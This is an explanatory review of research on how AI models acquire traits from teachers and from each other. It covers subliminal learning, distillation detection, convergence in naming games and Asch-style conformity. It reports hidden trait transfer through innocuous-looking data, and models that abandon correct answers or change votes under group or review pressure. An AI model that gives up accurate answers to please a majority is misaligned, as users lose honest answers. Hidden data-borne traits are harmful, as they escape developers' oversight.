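The potter's apprentices copied her waves along with her way of preparing clay. Models can likewise acquire a teacher's traits, even from data in which people can't see them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, and could begin its answer with "Purrfect!"

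Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often makes the student more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own.

Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and the student derive from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent evidence that a trait can also pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, developers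 who retrain all of a model's weights may never encounter the effect. The study could examine this only in open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The number-sequence result is weak support for the prestige model. An apprentice can copy waves from any potter, related or not, whereas the number sequences seem to pass on traits mainly between closely related models. The effect matters most when a company trains a model on output from another version of the same model. It is least likely when a developer trains a Qwen model on text from DeepSeek-R1, the kind of distillation that most resembles copying a prestigious stranger.

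### Style that passes between unrelated models

Writing style is a better test, because it can pass between models with different origins. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's summaries and answers. Shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide, but the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was more informative, because students tended to use the same grammatical patterns as their teachers.

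Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked which version best predicted a new text. They tested six public student models with known teachers, two for each family. The method identified the right teacher for all six and attributed between 63.3 and 93.6 percent of each student's texts to it, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing. One of the two GPT students was built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, so the resemblance can't come only from the model each developer started with.

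For commercial models whose teachers are not public, the same method attributed 93.8 percent of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2 percent of those by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6 percent of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. But the method chooses among only three families, so a high percentage may just mean that the other two match even less well. Ko and colleagues partly guard against this by counting texts that none of the three versions predicts better than the original language model does. These were at most 0.4 percent of the commercial models' texts, but about 70 percent of texts by two comparison models with no reported link to the three families.

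Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked leading models to name the author of each, without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77 percent of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 can therefore be closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own.

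Fable 5.2 attributed 93 percent of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot, but none of those by the company's next release, Kimi K3. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

These results fit other reports. Desai and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and others distilled Claude, Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI models, and a US government advisory stating that Alibaba distilled GPT-5. These reports identify the teacher models but don't explain why developers chose them.

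A detector that doesn't recognise a new model might also name a famous laboratory. Desai and colleagues conclude that this explains most cases in which the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude. One detector, Fable 5.2, was right only 51 percent of the time when it answered "Anthropic". Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions because the detectors also identified specific habits in their texts. All three detectors found Claude's dry wit, and one found its habit of putting spaces around dashes. They found these features far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts.

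The spaces around the dashes are the closest equivalent to the waves on the pots. They don't improve an answer, so a developer who wants Claude's skill at programming has no reason to want them. Claude's text could also have reached these models through ordinary web pages, but a gradual increase in machine text on the web would not easily explain such an abrupt change between two releases. Distillation is more likely, though the style alone can't prove it.

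### Models that give another company's name

Some models also misidentify their maker. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models said another organisation had developed them, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), most of the wrong names were Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model's mistaking itself for another company's assistant is weak evidence of distillation. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude. Text on the web mentions famous assistants far more than obscure ones, so a model that is unsure of its name may guess a common one even if it wasn't distilled from that assistant.

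A model can name itself correctly and still have been distilled from another. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on text from GPT models, yet Phi-4 did not score highest on a test of mistaken identity in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The paper suggests that Microsoft may have cleaned up the data about the model's identity. Developers can remove an inherited trait once they notice it, and a wrong company name is much easier to notice than a preference for certain sentence patterns.

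### What students fail to copy

Student models don't pick up every habit in their training data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, added metaphors to a set of about a thousand training examples and fine-tuned a small Llama model on it. After they added one example of a metaphor the model already favoured, the model used that metaphor in 48 to 92 percent of its answers on the topic. After they added one example of its sixth favourite, it used that one in at most 12 percent. When the added example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and most often compared time to a river.

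This is an example of attraction, in which copying pulls items towards forms the copier already favours. It could make a student look like its teacher when both already had the same preference. But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. Those repetitions made up less than 1 percent of the training set, though the model went through the set several times. A teacher that writes a million examples can repeat its habits thousands of times, so attraction probably slows the spread of odd habits in large-scale distillation more than it prevents it.

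For a while, models trained on another model's outputs seemed to copy little more than its style. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and found that they imitated its style much better than its factual accuracy. A person reading a few answers could easily have overestimated these models. If distilled models had continued to copy mostly style, distillation would be a clear case of harmful prestige bias, in which learners copy a successful demonstrator's manner but not its skill.

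Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-7B on 1.2 million worked examples from QwQ-32B, without the reinforcement learning that many rival models use. It solved 53 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, while the first model in the same series had solved 13 percent. It also did well on tests that the researchers had set aside while designing the dataset, so they probably had not merely tuned the data to a few benchmarks.

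The students seem to need many good demonstrations of reasoning more than they need correct examples. Guha and colleagues tried removing answers that another model judged wrong, or that disagreed with the majority, but none of their filters helped significantly. So a student can learn a useful method from a teacher that gets some answers wrong, and developers have less reason to clean the data.

### Popular items and popular sources

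Prestige may also affect what models mention. If a model recommends a paper, product or piece of software that is already well known, the recommendation makes it even better known. This is prestige bias only if the model favours a paper because its author is famous, rather than because many texts cite it.

A model that strongly favors popular papers may be recommending each paper only in proportion to its citations, which would not be conformity. A researcher could test for prestige bias by putting a famous author's name on half the copies of a little-known paper and checking whether models recommend those copies more often.

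Some evidence suggests that models go beyond proportional copying. In 2024, Andres Algaba and colleagues had language models suggest references for passages from recent machine-learning papers. The suggested works had more citations than those the human authors chose. This shows that the models favored popular works more than people did, but it doesn't separate the effect of citation counts from that of the cited authors' fame.

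In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for a one-word example from each of 96 categories, eight times per category. Toyota made up 94 percent of the answers for car brands, Everest 96 percent for mountains and hammer 95 percent for tools. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

The models' most common answer was the word that occurs most often in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, they named "carrot" as a vegetable much more often than "potato", although "potato" is the more frequent word. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have had an average share of about 12 percent instead of 63 percent. But word frequency is a poor measure of how popular something is as an example, because people write about potatoes for many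 reasons other than to name a typical vegetable. The comparison with people's answers is therefore better evidence of excessive concentration, though it doesn't identify the cause.

The form of the question can also change which answer is most common. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, the most common answer was Picasso, at 59 percent. Without the one-word limit, models most often began with Vincent van Gogh. An experiment that used only one of these prompts could mistake an effect of the format for a model's general tendency to name a particular painter.

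None of this establishes a feedback loop. For a loop to form, people or AI agents would have to act on the recommendations and write more about the recommended items. That text would have to enter the training data of later models, and those models would have to favour the same items even more strongly as a result. Each step is plausible, but no study seems to have followed a product or a paper through all of them.

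Changes between model generations offer only a weak test. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly typical answers, as would happen in a loop, but the newest Claude models reversed the trend. There was no general trend across the companies after accounting for the models' size and price class. Developers change so much between releases that even a consistent trend could have many causes.

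A controlled version of the Music Lab experiment could settle whether popularity feeds on itself. Researchers could train several separate lines of models on the same initial texts about invented products, have each generation write recommendations, and add these to the next generation's training data. If it does, different products should become favourites in different lines.

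## AI agents that read each other's messages: measured conformity

Training several lines of models takes a long time, but experiments on AI agents that read each other's messages are quick. In these experiments, researchers can look for the same S-shaped curve they used to test people for conformity.

### A direct measurement

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used a naming game, in which agents exchange labels for the same thing until they settle on one. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja" and "vokhg". Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had received. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, a speaker and a listener. The speaker read its own memory and sent a label, and the listener added that label to its memory and dropped the oldest one. The prompt mentioned no reward or goal of agreeing, and it did not identify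 the senders of the labels.

In the experiments on people, participants' attachment to their own first answers often outweighed the majority's influence. Meaningless labels avoid this problem. A model is unlikely to favor "fmhja" over "vokhg" at the outset, so its choice depends mostly on its memory.

For two labels, the equation that Minegishi and colleagues fitted is

x = m + w m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

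where m is a label's share of the agent's memory, x is the chance that the agent sends that label, and w is the strength of the agent's response to the majority. As they point out, this is Boyd and Richerson's formula, with w in place of D and remembered labels in place of demonstrators.

They estimated w from every label that the agents sent in the main experiment, and allowed separately for a tendency to repeat the latest label received. The table shows the results for three families of open models, with the chance that the equation gives for a label that fills 60 percent of the memory:

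| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 (77%) | 3.19 (75%) | 2.52 (72%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 (74%) | 1.55 (67%) | 0.22 (61%) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 (74%) | 1.92 (69%) | 0.80 (64%) |

The smallest Qwen 3.5 model is almost an unbiased copier, while most of the others conform more strongly than any rule based on three demonstrators can produce. Near an even split, a strength of 3.44 has about the same effect as copying the majority of eleven random memories. That strength corresponds to a conformity exponent of about 2.7, compared with 1.25 or less for the papal names.

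When w is above 1, the equation must be wrong near unanimity because it predicts probabilities above 100 percent. For the largest Gemma model, this happens once the majority exceeds about 71 percent. If 16 of the 20 memories show the same label, the equation gives that model a 113 percent chance of sending it. The fit included such lopsided memories, where the real response can't be as steep because it can't exceed 100 percent, so the fit probably understates conformity near an even split.

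The value of w reflects how agents respond to a majority of messages rather than of individuals, so a speaker whom a listener meets five times counts five times. A sampling temperature below 1 would also raise w, so the number describes a model together with its settings.

### Why the stronger model's label wins

Minegishi and colleagues also mixed models of different sizes. Each population had 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent's memory initially contained only its own model's label. They ran 108 trials for each of seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. In every family, the large model's label won most often and the medium model's label came second. The large Gemma 4 model's label won 78 percent of its trials, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. When three models of similar size from different families competed,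 their labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of trials, which is too close to establish a favourite.

The listeners don't know who sent a label, so they can't favour any sender, and the program picks every agent as speaker equally often. Copying is therefore spread almost evenly over all 24 agents, and the effective number of demonstrators is close to 24. An observer might well mistake the result for prestige bias, since the whole group ends up using the word of its most capable members.

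The stronger model wins because it conforms more consistently to the majority in its memory, and that majority is at first its own label. Suppose a group has equal numbers of agents running the largest and smallest Qwen 3.5 models, and 60 percent of the labels in each agent's memory are still its own model's. The large model's agents send their label 74 percent of the time, and the small model's agents send theirs 61 percent of the time. The large model's label then makes up 56 percent of all messages, and every agent's memory gradually shifts towards it.

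The effect of memory length fits this explanation, since a longer memory preserves the original label for longer. In contests between the two larger Qwen 2.5 models, the larger of the two won 56 percent of trials with a memory of six labels and 92 percent with a memory of 40. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that the cause is in-context learning, which tends to improve with model size. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate in-context learning from other differences between large and small models.

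Their mathematical account of whole populations is less successful than their measurement of single agents. It assigns each label the strength of the model that introduced it, and predicts that the group will move towards the labels of stronger models. But the small model won 7 to 9 percent of trials in these three families. In the Qwen 3.5 trials that it won, the group moved in the predicted direction in only 42 percent of rounds, because once a label spreads, the large model's agents also send it and amplify it. A corrected version fits these trials better but treats all the labels as equally attractive final states, so it no longer predicts the winner. An early lead may decide the outcome, as in the Qwen example, but predicting it would then require tracking individual memories instead of the group average.

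Minegishi and colleagues also estimated the strengths from the trials whose results they wanted to explain. They describe the agreement as a test of consistency, not a prediction of new results.

### Agreement by luck or by a weak preference

Agents can also reach agreement without conformity. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied the same kind of game in populations of agents that all ran the same model and started with empty memories. In his mathematical model, each agent has a probability for each label and sends a label drawn from those probabilities. The listener then moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the label it receives.

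This rule is unbiased, because the average probabilities in the group are as likely to move one way as the other. If agents could send their full probabilities, a group with no preference would stay undecided forever. But an agent split 50/50 has to send one label or the other, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. The effects of these choices accumulate until one label takes over, as one pattern eventually did among the potters.

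If drift alone produces agreement, the number of messages needed to reach it should grow with the square of the number of agents. Tanaka found roughly this growth for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in groups of 2 to 32. Growth was much slower in Minegishi and colleagues' experiments, where going from 3 to 24 agents multiplied the number of messages by 14 to 19, compared with the 64 expected from drift alone. Conformity could explain the difference, because agents that favor the more common option widen its lead. However, the two experiments used different starting memories and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

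A weak preference makes little difference in a small group but can decide the outcome in a large one. Suppose that every speaker slightly favours one of two labels, which raises the log odds of sending it by h. Tanaka's model gives that label the following chance of winning from an even start:

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

where N is the number of agents. For example, if h is 0.01, an undecided agent sends the favoured label 50.25 percent of the time. With α at 0.2, that label wins 60 percent of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. The larger group averages out more of the random variation, so the small preference has time to take effect. Tanaka saw the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". Either word could win with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

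Temperature moves the boundary between luck and systematic change. Tanaka compares the two with the ratio

(N/α) × |1/T − 1|

Drift dominates when this ratio is well below 1, and the temperature effect dominates when it is well above 1. With α = 0.2, the ratio reaches 1 at about 20 agents when T = 0.99, but is already 2.5 with two agents when T = 0.8. Even when the temperature effect dominates, luck can still decide which label wins, because a low temperature favours whichever label gets ahead.

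The same comparison works for conformity from any source. With two labels, w/2 replaces 1/T − 1. In Minegishi and colleagues' game, each new message replaces one of an agent's 20 memories, so α is about 1/20. Even the weakest conformity they measured, w = 0.22, gives a ratio of about 50 for 24 agents. By this estimate, drift mostly decided which label got an early lead, and conformity then increased that lead.

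### Preferences that appear only in groups

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had already found that groups of agents can favour one name much more consistently than chance would explain. In one set of runs, with 40 for each pair of names, agents always settled on M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob. They chose F over J in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

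The follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, compared the preferences of single agents and whole groups across four models and eleven pairs of words. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory of up to five encounters, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

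Group size had a large effect. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", a single agent had almost no preference, but "African" won 59.9 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Tanaka's formula, fitted to the result for 3 agents, predicts 79 percent for 10 agents and nearly 100 percent for 100. It correctly predicts that "African" wins more often in larger groups, but the actual increase was slower.

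Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Neither drift nor a simple conformist rule would cause this reversal. It probably comes from a form of attraction that depends on memory, since a model may favour one word before it has seen any messages and the other afterwards. Groups of different models can also settle on different words from almost the same individual starting point. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

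These results are weaker evidence of conformity than the measurements of w, because Flint and colleagues told the agents that they would gain 100 points for matching a partner and lose 50 for failing to match. Choosing the most common word is a sensible way to earn points, even for a model that would not favour majorities without a reward.

### When the majority outweighs a preference

Real questions are rarely as neutral as a choice between two meaningless strings. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions, including cats or dogs and mandatory or voluntary voting. An agent saw a list showing which opinion each of the other agents supported, then chose one of the two opinions. It had no memory, even of its own previous choice.

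If L is the lead of opinion A over opinion B, measured as the difference between their shares, the chance of choosing A was close to

1 / (1 + e^(−2β(L + h)))

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its preference for A. Unlike the cubic equation, this curve always stays between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference, it multiplies a small lead by β, so β above 1 means conformity near an even split.

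The equation separates an agent's own preference from its response to others. If h is 0.2, for example, the agent is undecided when 60 percent of the others hold opinion B. If β is high enough and h is small enough, a group can get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. With β = 2, this can happen if a majority of less than about 63 percent can cancel an agent's preference.

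More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. When groups of Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently settled on self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept it. But the agents always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, because that preference was too strong for any starting majority to overcome.

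De Marzo and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, and found no significant differences between 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature sharpens the model's answer to each prompt separately, and the program shuffled the list and renamed the agents every time. If a model is already nearly certain of its answer to each particular list, a lower temperature changes its answers very little. If temperature acted on the whole curve instead, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 should multiply β by five.

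Agents that read the opinions of the whole group may also fail to agree when the group is large. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes another study by De Marzo's team, in which the largest group that could agree was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still coordinated in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. In Tanaka's game, however, where each message went to only one agent, 800 GPT-4o agents settled on "Cat", so the limit depends on how agents communicate as well as on the model.

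### When agents know who is speaking

Prestige bias requires information about the demonstrator. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, added such information to a version of Asch's experiment. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, such as comparing line lengths and answering science questions. Each model saw again only the questions it had answered correctly on its own, this time with seven scripted participants all giving the same wrong answer.

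The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of cases when the participants had no group labels. Like Asch's version, the experiment measures how readily a model abandons a correct answer it can give on its own. Neither experiment tests whether the chance of copying a majority exceeds that majority's share of the group.

The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the seven participants were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were labelled as members of another group. The three pairs of groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, and the arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Models resisted outsiders most under the arbitrary labels, adopting the other group's wrong answer at a rate of only 4.2 percent. They followed human majorities, however, about as often as they followed unlabelled participants.

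In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the correct answer greatly reduced conformity. For the models, replacing one member of the wrong majority with a correct participant from the same group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct participant was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4 percent, perhaps because the outsider's answer drew attention to the division between the groups.

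Copying one's own group is not prestige bias, because the group's members need not have a high reputation. Soffer and colleagues came closer to testing prestige when they described the participants as "safety-aligned" or not. Models followed the wrong answer in 19.6 percent of cases when the participants were described as safety-aligned and 6.2 percent when they were described as not. Being safety-aligned is little evidence of skill at comparing lines, so this looks like a first-order prestige cue that carries over to an unrelated subject.

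Most of these effects shrank when the models explained their reasoning before answering. The rate without group labels fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and the averages for majorities from the model's own group and from the other group no longer differed significantly from that rate. The results may therefore apply more to quick answers from small models than to agents that reason at length.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. They asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana, and assigned each model a private preference. Other participants then said they preferred the other fruit. If a model changes its vote more often when the others can see the vote, social pressure explains the change better than information about fruit does.

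With four other participants, four of the six models conformed more in a named ballot than in a secret one. Naming the ballot hardly changed GPT-5.1's conformity, but it conformed much more when the prompt said that the vote would count in a performance review. A model could vote this way without fearing a bad review, because its training text contains many descriptions of people who do fear one, and imitating them would produce the same votes.

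Bito and colleagues also came close to testing a second-order prestige cue directly, by including in the prompt a history of earlier meetings in which the others had repeatedly supported one speaker. Four of the six models followed this popular speaker more often than they followed someone who did not appear in the history. When a different speaker only wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one, three models conformed more, one conformed less and two never conformed.

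The history also showed that the popular speaker had won the earlier votes by 15 to 4 and 16 to 3. A model could use this to predict the next winner and join the expected majority, so the experiment can't fully separate prestige from conformity. A clearer test would use a secret ballot and show who had received support but leave out the results. The 120 repetitions per condition also add less evidence than 120 independent trials would, because most of the models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1 and would give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time.

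### Evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents, so researchers can observe agents there outside short experiments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents interacted a great deal but did not become more alike. The network's overall topics soon stabilised, but individual agents remained diverse and changed only modestly. Some agents became influential, but only temporarily.

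*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more adaptation. Agents in the same community converged on shared ways of interacting and objected when others broke them. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved further from their declared personas.

These findings are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of behaviour. Agents can adopt a community's style of greeting or arguing and still write about different things. They can also post more after an upvote without learning which posts earn upvotes. The findings conflict more sharply on how much agents change at all, which the two studies measured differently.

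Henrich and Boyd's model would predict shared norms within a community and different norms elsewhere. But agents in a programming community may also write alike because of its subject or its posted rules. The lack of lasting leaders on Moltbook counts against strong prestige bias there, at least the kind that produced one permanent leader in Nakata and colleagues' simulations.

### What remains when the context is gone

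An agent in the naming game that loses the messages in its memory becomes as undecided as it was at the start. But a group can preserve a convention longer than its individual members can. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them. The remaining agents kept the new opinion even though none had any memory of the added agents, because each still saw it in the others' current choices. A new agent joining such a group would probably adopt it too. The convention disappears if all the agents restart at once with empty memories.

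A convention can survive a restart if the agents' saved notes preserve it, or if developers train a new model on the transcripts. None of these experiments included that training, so they don't show how much of a group's conformity would carry over to the next model.

Suppose developers collect the final choices of many separate groups and train a new model to copy them without bias. A simple calculation suggests that the new model's diversity would depend on whether the groups agreed by luck. If each group settles on one of two words by pure luck, about half of the groups choose each word, and the new model learns both equally well even though every group was uniform. If the groups share a weak preference, larger groups produce less diverse training data. With Flint and colleagues' figures for "White" and "African", groups of 3 would produce training data split about 60/40, with a diversity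 H of 0.48. Groups of 100 would produce a split of 98/2, and H would fall to 0.04.

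## Why AI models give similar answers: testing the rival explanations

The agents in those experiments agreed after reading each other's messages. AI models also give similar answers when each works alone. Conformist or prestige-biased copying during training could explain this, but so could several causes that involve no such bias.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

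When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues found two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They did not establish the causes, but mentioned shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possibilities.

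Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A language model read all 750 answers and labeled what each one compared time to, and some answers made several comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket but ahead of many rarer comparisons. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor and many less common ones, rather than two clusters.

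Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that the baseline compares answers to different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will always look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

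Neither study shows whether people would have given more varied answers. The metaphor of time as a river goes back to Heraclitus, so models that use it constantly may just be reflecting human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most participants had used AI to write them.

The One-Word Census, which doesn't depend on embeddings, found that models are more alike than people, at least on a simple task. When Parikh asked the 105 models to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". For 14 categories, he could compare each model's most frequent answer with the first answer that people gave. The leading answer accounted for 75 percent of the models but only 34 percent of the people. The effective number of answers, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people were American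 students in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied even more.

Parikh calls a model conformist if it gives the answers that other models commonly give. This differs from conformist transmission, because a model that had never encountered another model's output could still get a very high conformity score by answering "oak" whenever someone asks for a tree.

### Five causes and their distinctive predictions

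At least five causes could produce this similarity. Models learn from much of the same human writing. Many also descend from the same earlier models. Developers use preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people, or another model, judge to be better. Attraction may pull texts towards forms that models already favour. Finally, models may have learned from each other's output with a conformist or prestige bias. Each cause predicts something that the others do not:

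| Cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared human training data | Separately trained models favour the same answers even if all their training text is older than chatbots |
| Common ancestry | Related models share rare answers that unrelated models seldom give |
| Preference tuning | Similarity rises sharply at this stage of training, towards answers that the judges score highly |
| Attraction | Texts that start out different move towards the same form, even when each copier sees only one demonstrator |
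| Conformist or prestige-biased copying | The winning answer changes if researchers change only which answer is common, or only who gives it |

Drift also removes variety, but separate lines of models that only drift should end up with different answers.

### What base models already favour

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Fortier and colleagues tested base versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen, which three organisations had trained separately. When Llama was given the start of a metaphor about time, it completed it with varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of its responses. OLMo compared it to a thief in 85 percent, and Qwen did so in 76 percent. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow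 and language to a bridge.

These preferences existed before any preference tuning, but they may not come from human writing. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help" in the prompt sounds like a chatbot, so it may have led the base models to imitate chatbot text from the web. Llama also converged on rivers and thieves when its prompt contained three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, instead of the chatbot phrase. But a list of clichés makes another cliché more likely, and less conventional examples moderately reduced the convergence. Researchers could settle this by repeating the test on a model whose training text ends before chatbots became common.

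Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the census's leading answers, about six in each category. The base models already ranked the census's most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. In the largest model he tested, supervised fine-tuning, the next stage of training, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, left that share at 68 percent but raised the leading answer's average probability from 44 to 58 percent. Pretraining thus seems to strongly influence which answer leads, and later training seems to increase its lead.

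Human writing alone doesn't explain the size of the lead. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31 percent of people's first answers. A conformity exponent above 1 would exaggerate the lead but keep the answers in the same order. For fruit, 14 percent of people said "orange" first, so it should remain a prominent alternative to "apple". The models said "orange" in only 3 of 828 answers, and when they didn't say "apple", they said "mango" 77 percent of the time. The human answers came from students in 2004 and are only a rough guide to what people write on the web, but something other than exaggeration probably led the models to say "mango" more often than "orange".

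### How much follows the family tree

If ancestry matters, two GPT models should share unusual answers that a GPT model and a Llama model do not. Parikh looked for such matches after adjusting for how often each model departs from the most common answer and how rare its alternatives usually are. No single pair of models stood out, which is unsurprising with only 96 questions. When he pooled the pairs by family, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than expected. In 56 of 93 cases, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, whereas about 43 would be expected if there were no special family resemblance.

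Family resemblance is therefore real, but it can't explain why nearly every family answers "oak". Models from one company usually share training data and methods as well as ancestors, so the excess of 13 cases may not all come from inheritance. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a model can inherit habits from a teacher outside its family.

Closely related models can also behave very differently. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek had trained V3.2 further and used a new reinforcement-learning method, so later training can undo much of an earlier release's uniformity.

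### Preference tuning

In the usual form of preference tuning, a reward score represents how much the judges like each answer, and a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, an answer that had probability p_i and receives reward r_i ends up with

p_i' = p_i e^(r_i/β) / Σp_j e^(r_j/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, a slight difference in reward has a large effect. Suppose that two answers are equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the split changes from 50/50 to 88/12. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Parikh cites, showed that common settings of this method aim at a distribution with a single peak.

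This is a content bias, in that the model responds only to a score, but the result can look exactly like conformity to a majority if judges like what is familiar. Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's probability, so that r_i = c ln p_i. The formula then becomes the exponent form of conformist transmission, with a = 1 + c/β. If c is a quarter of β, the exponent is 1.25, the same as when sampling at T = 0.8, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

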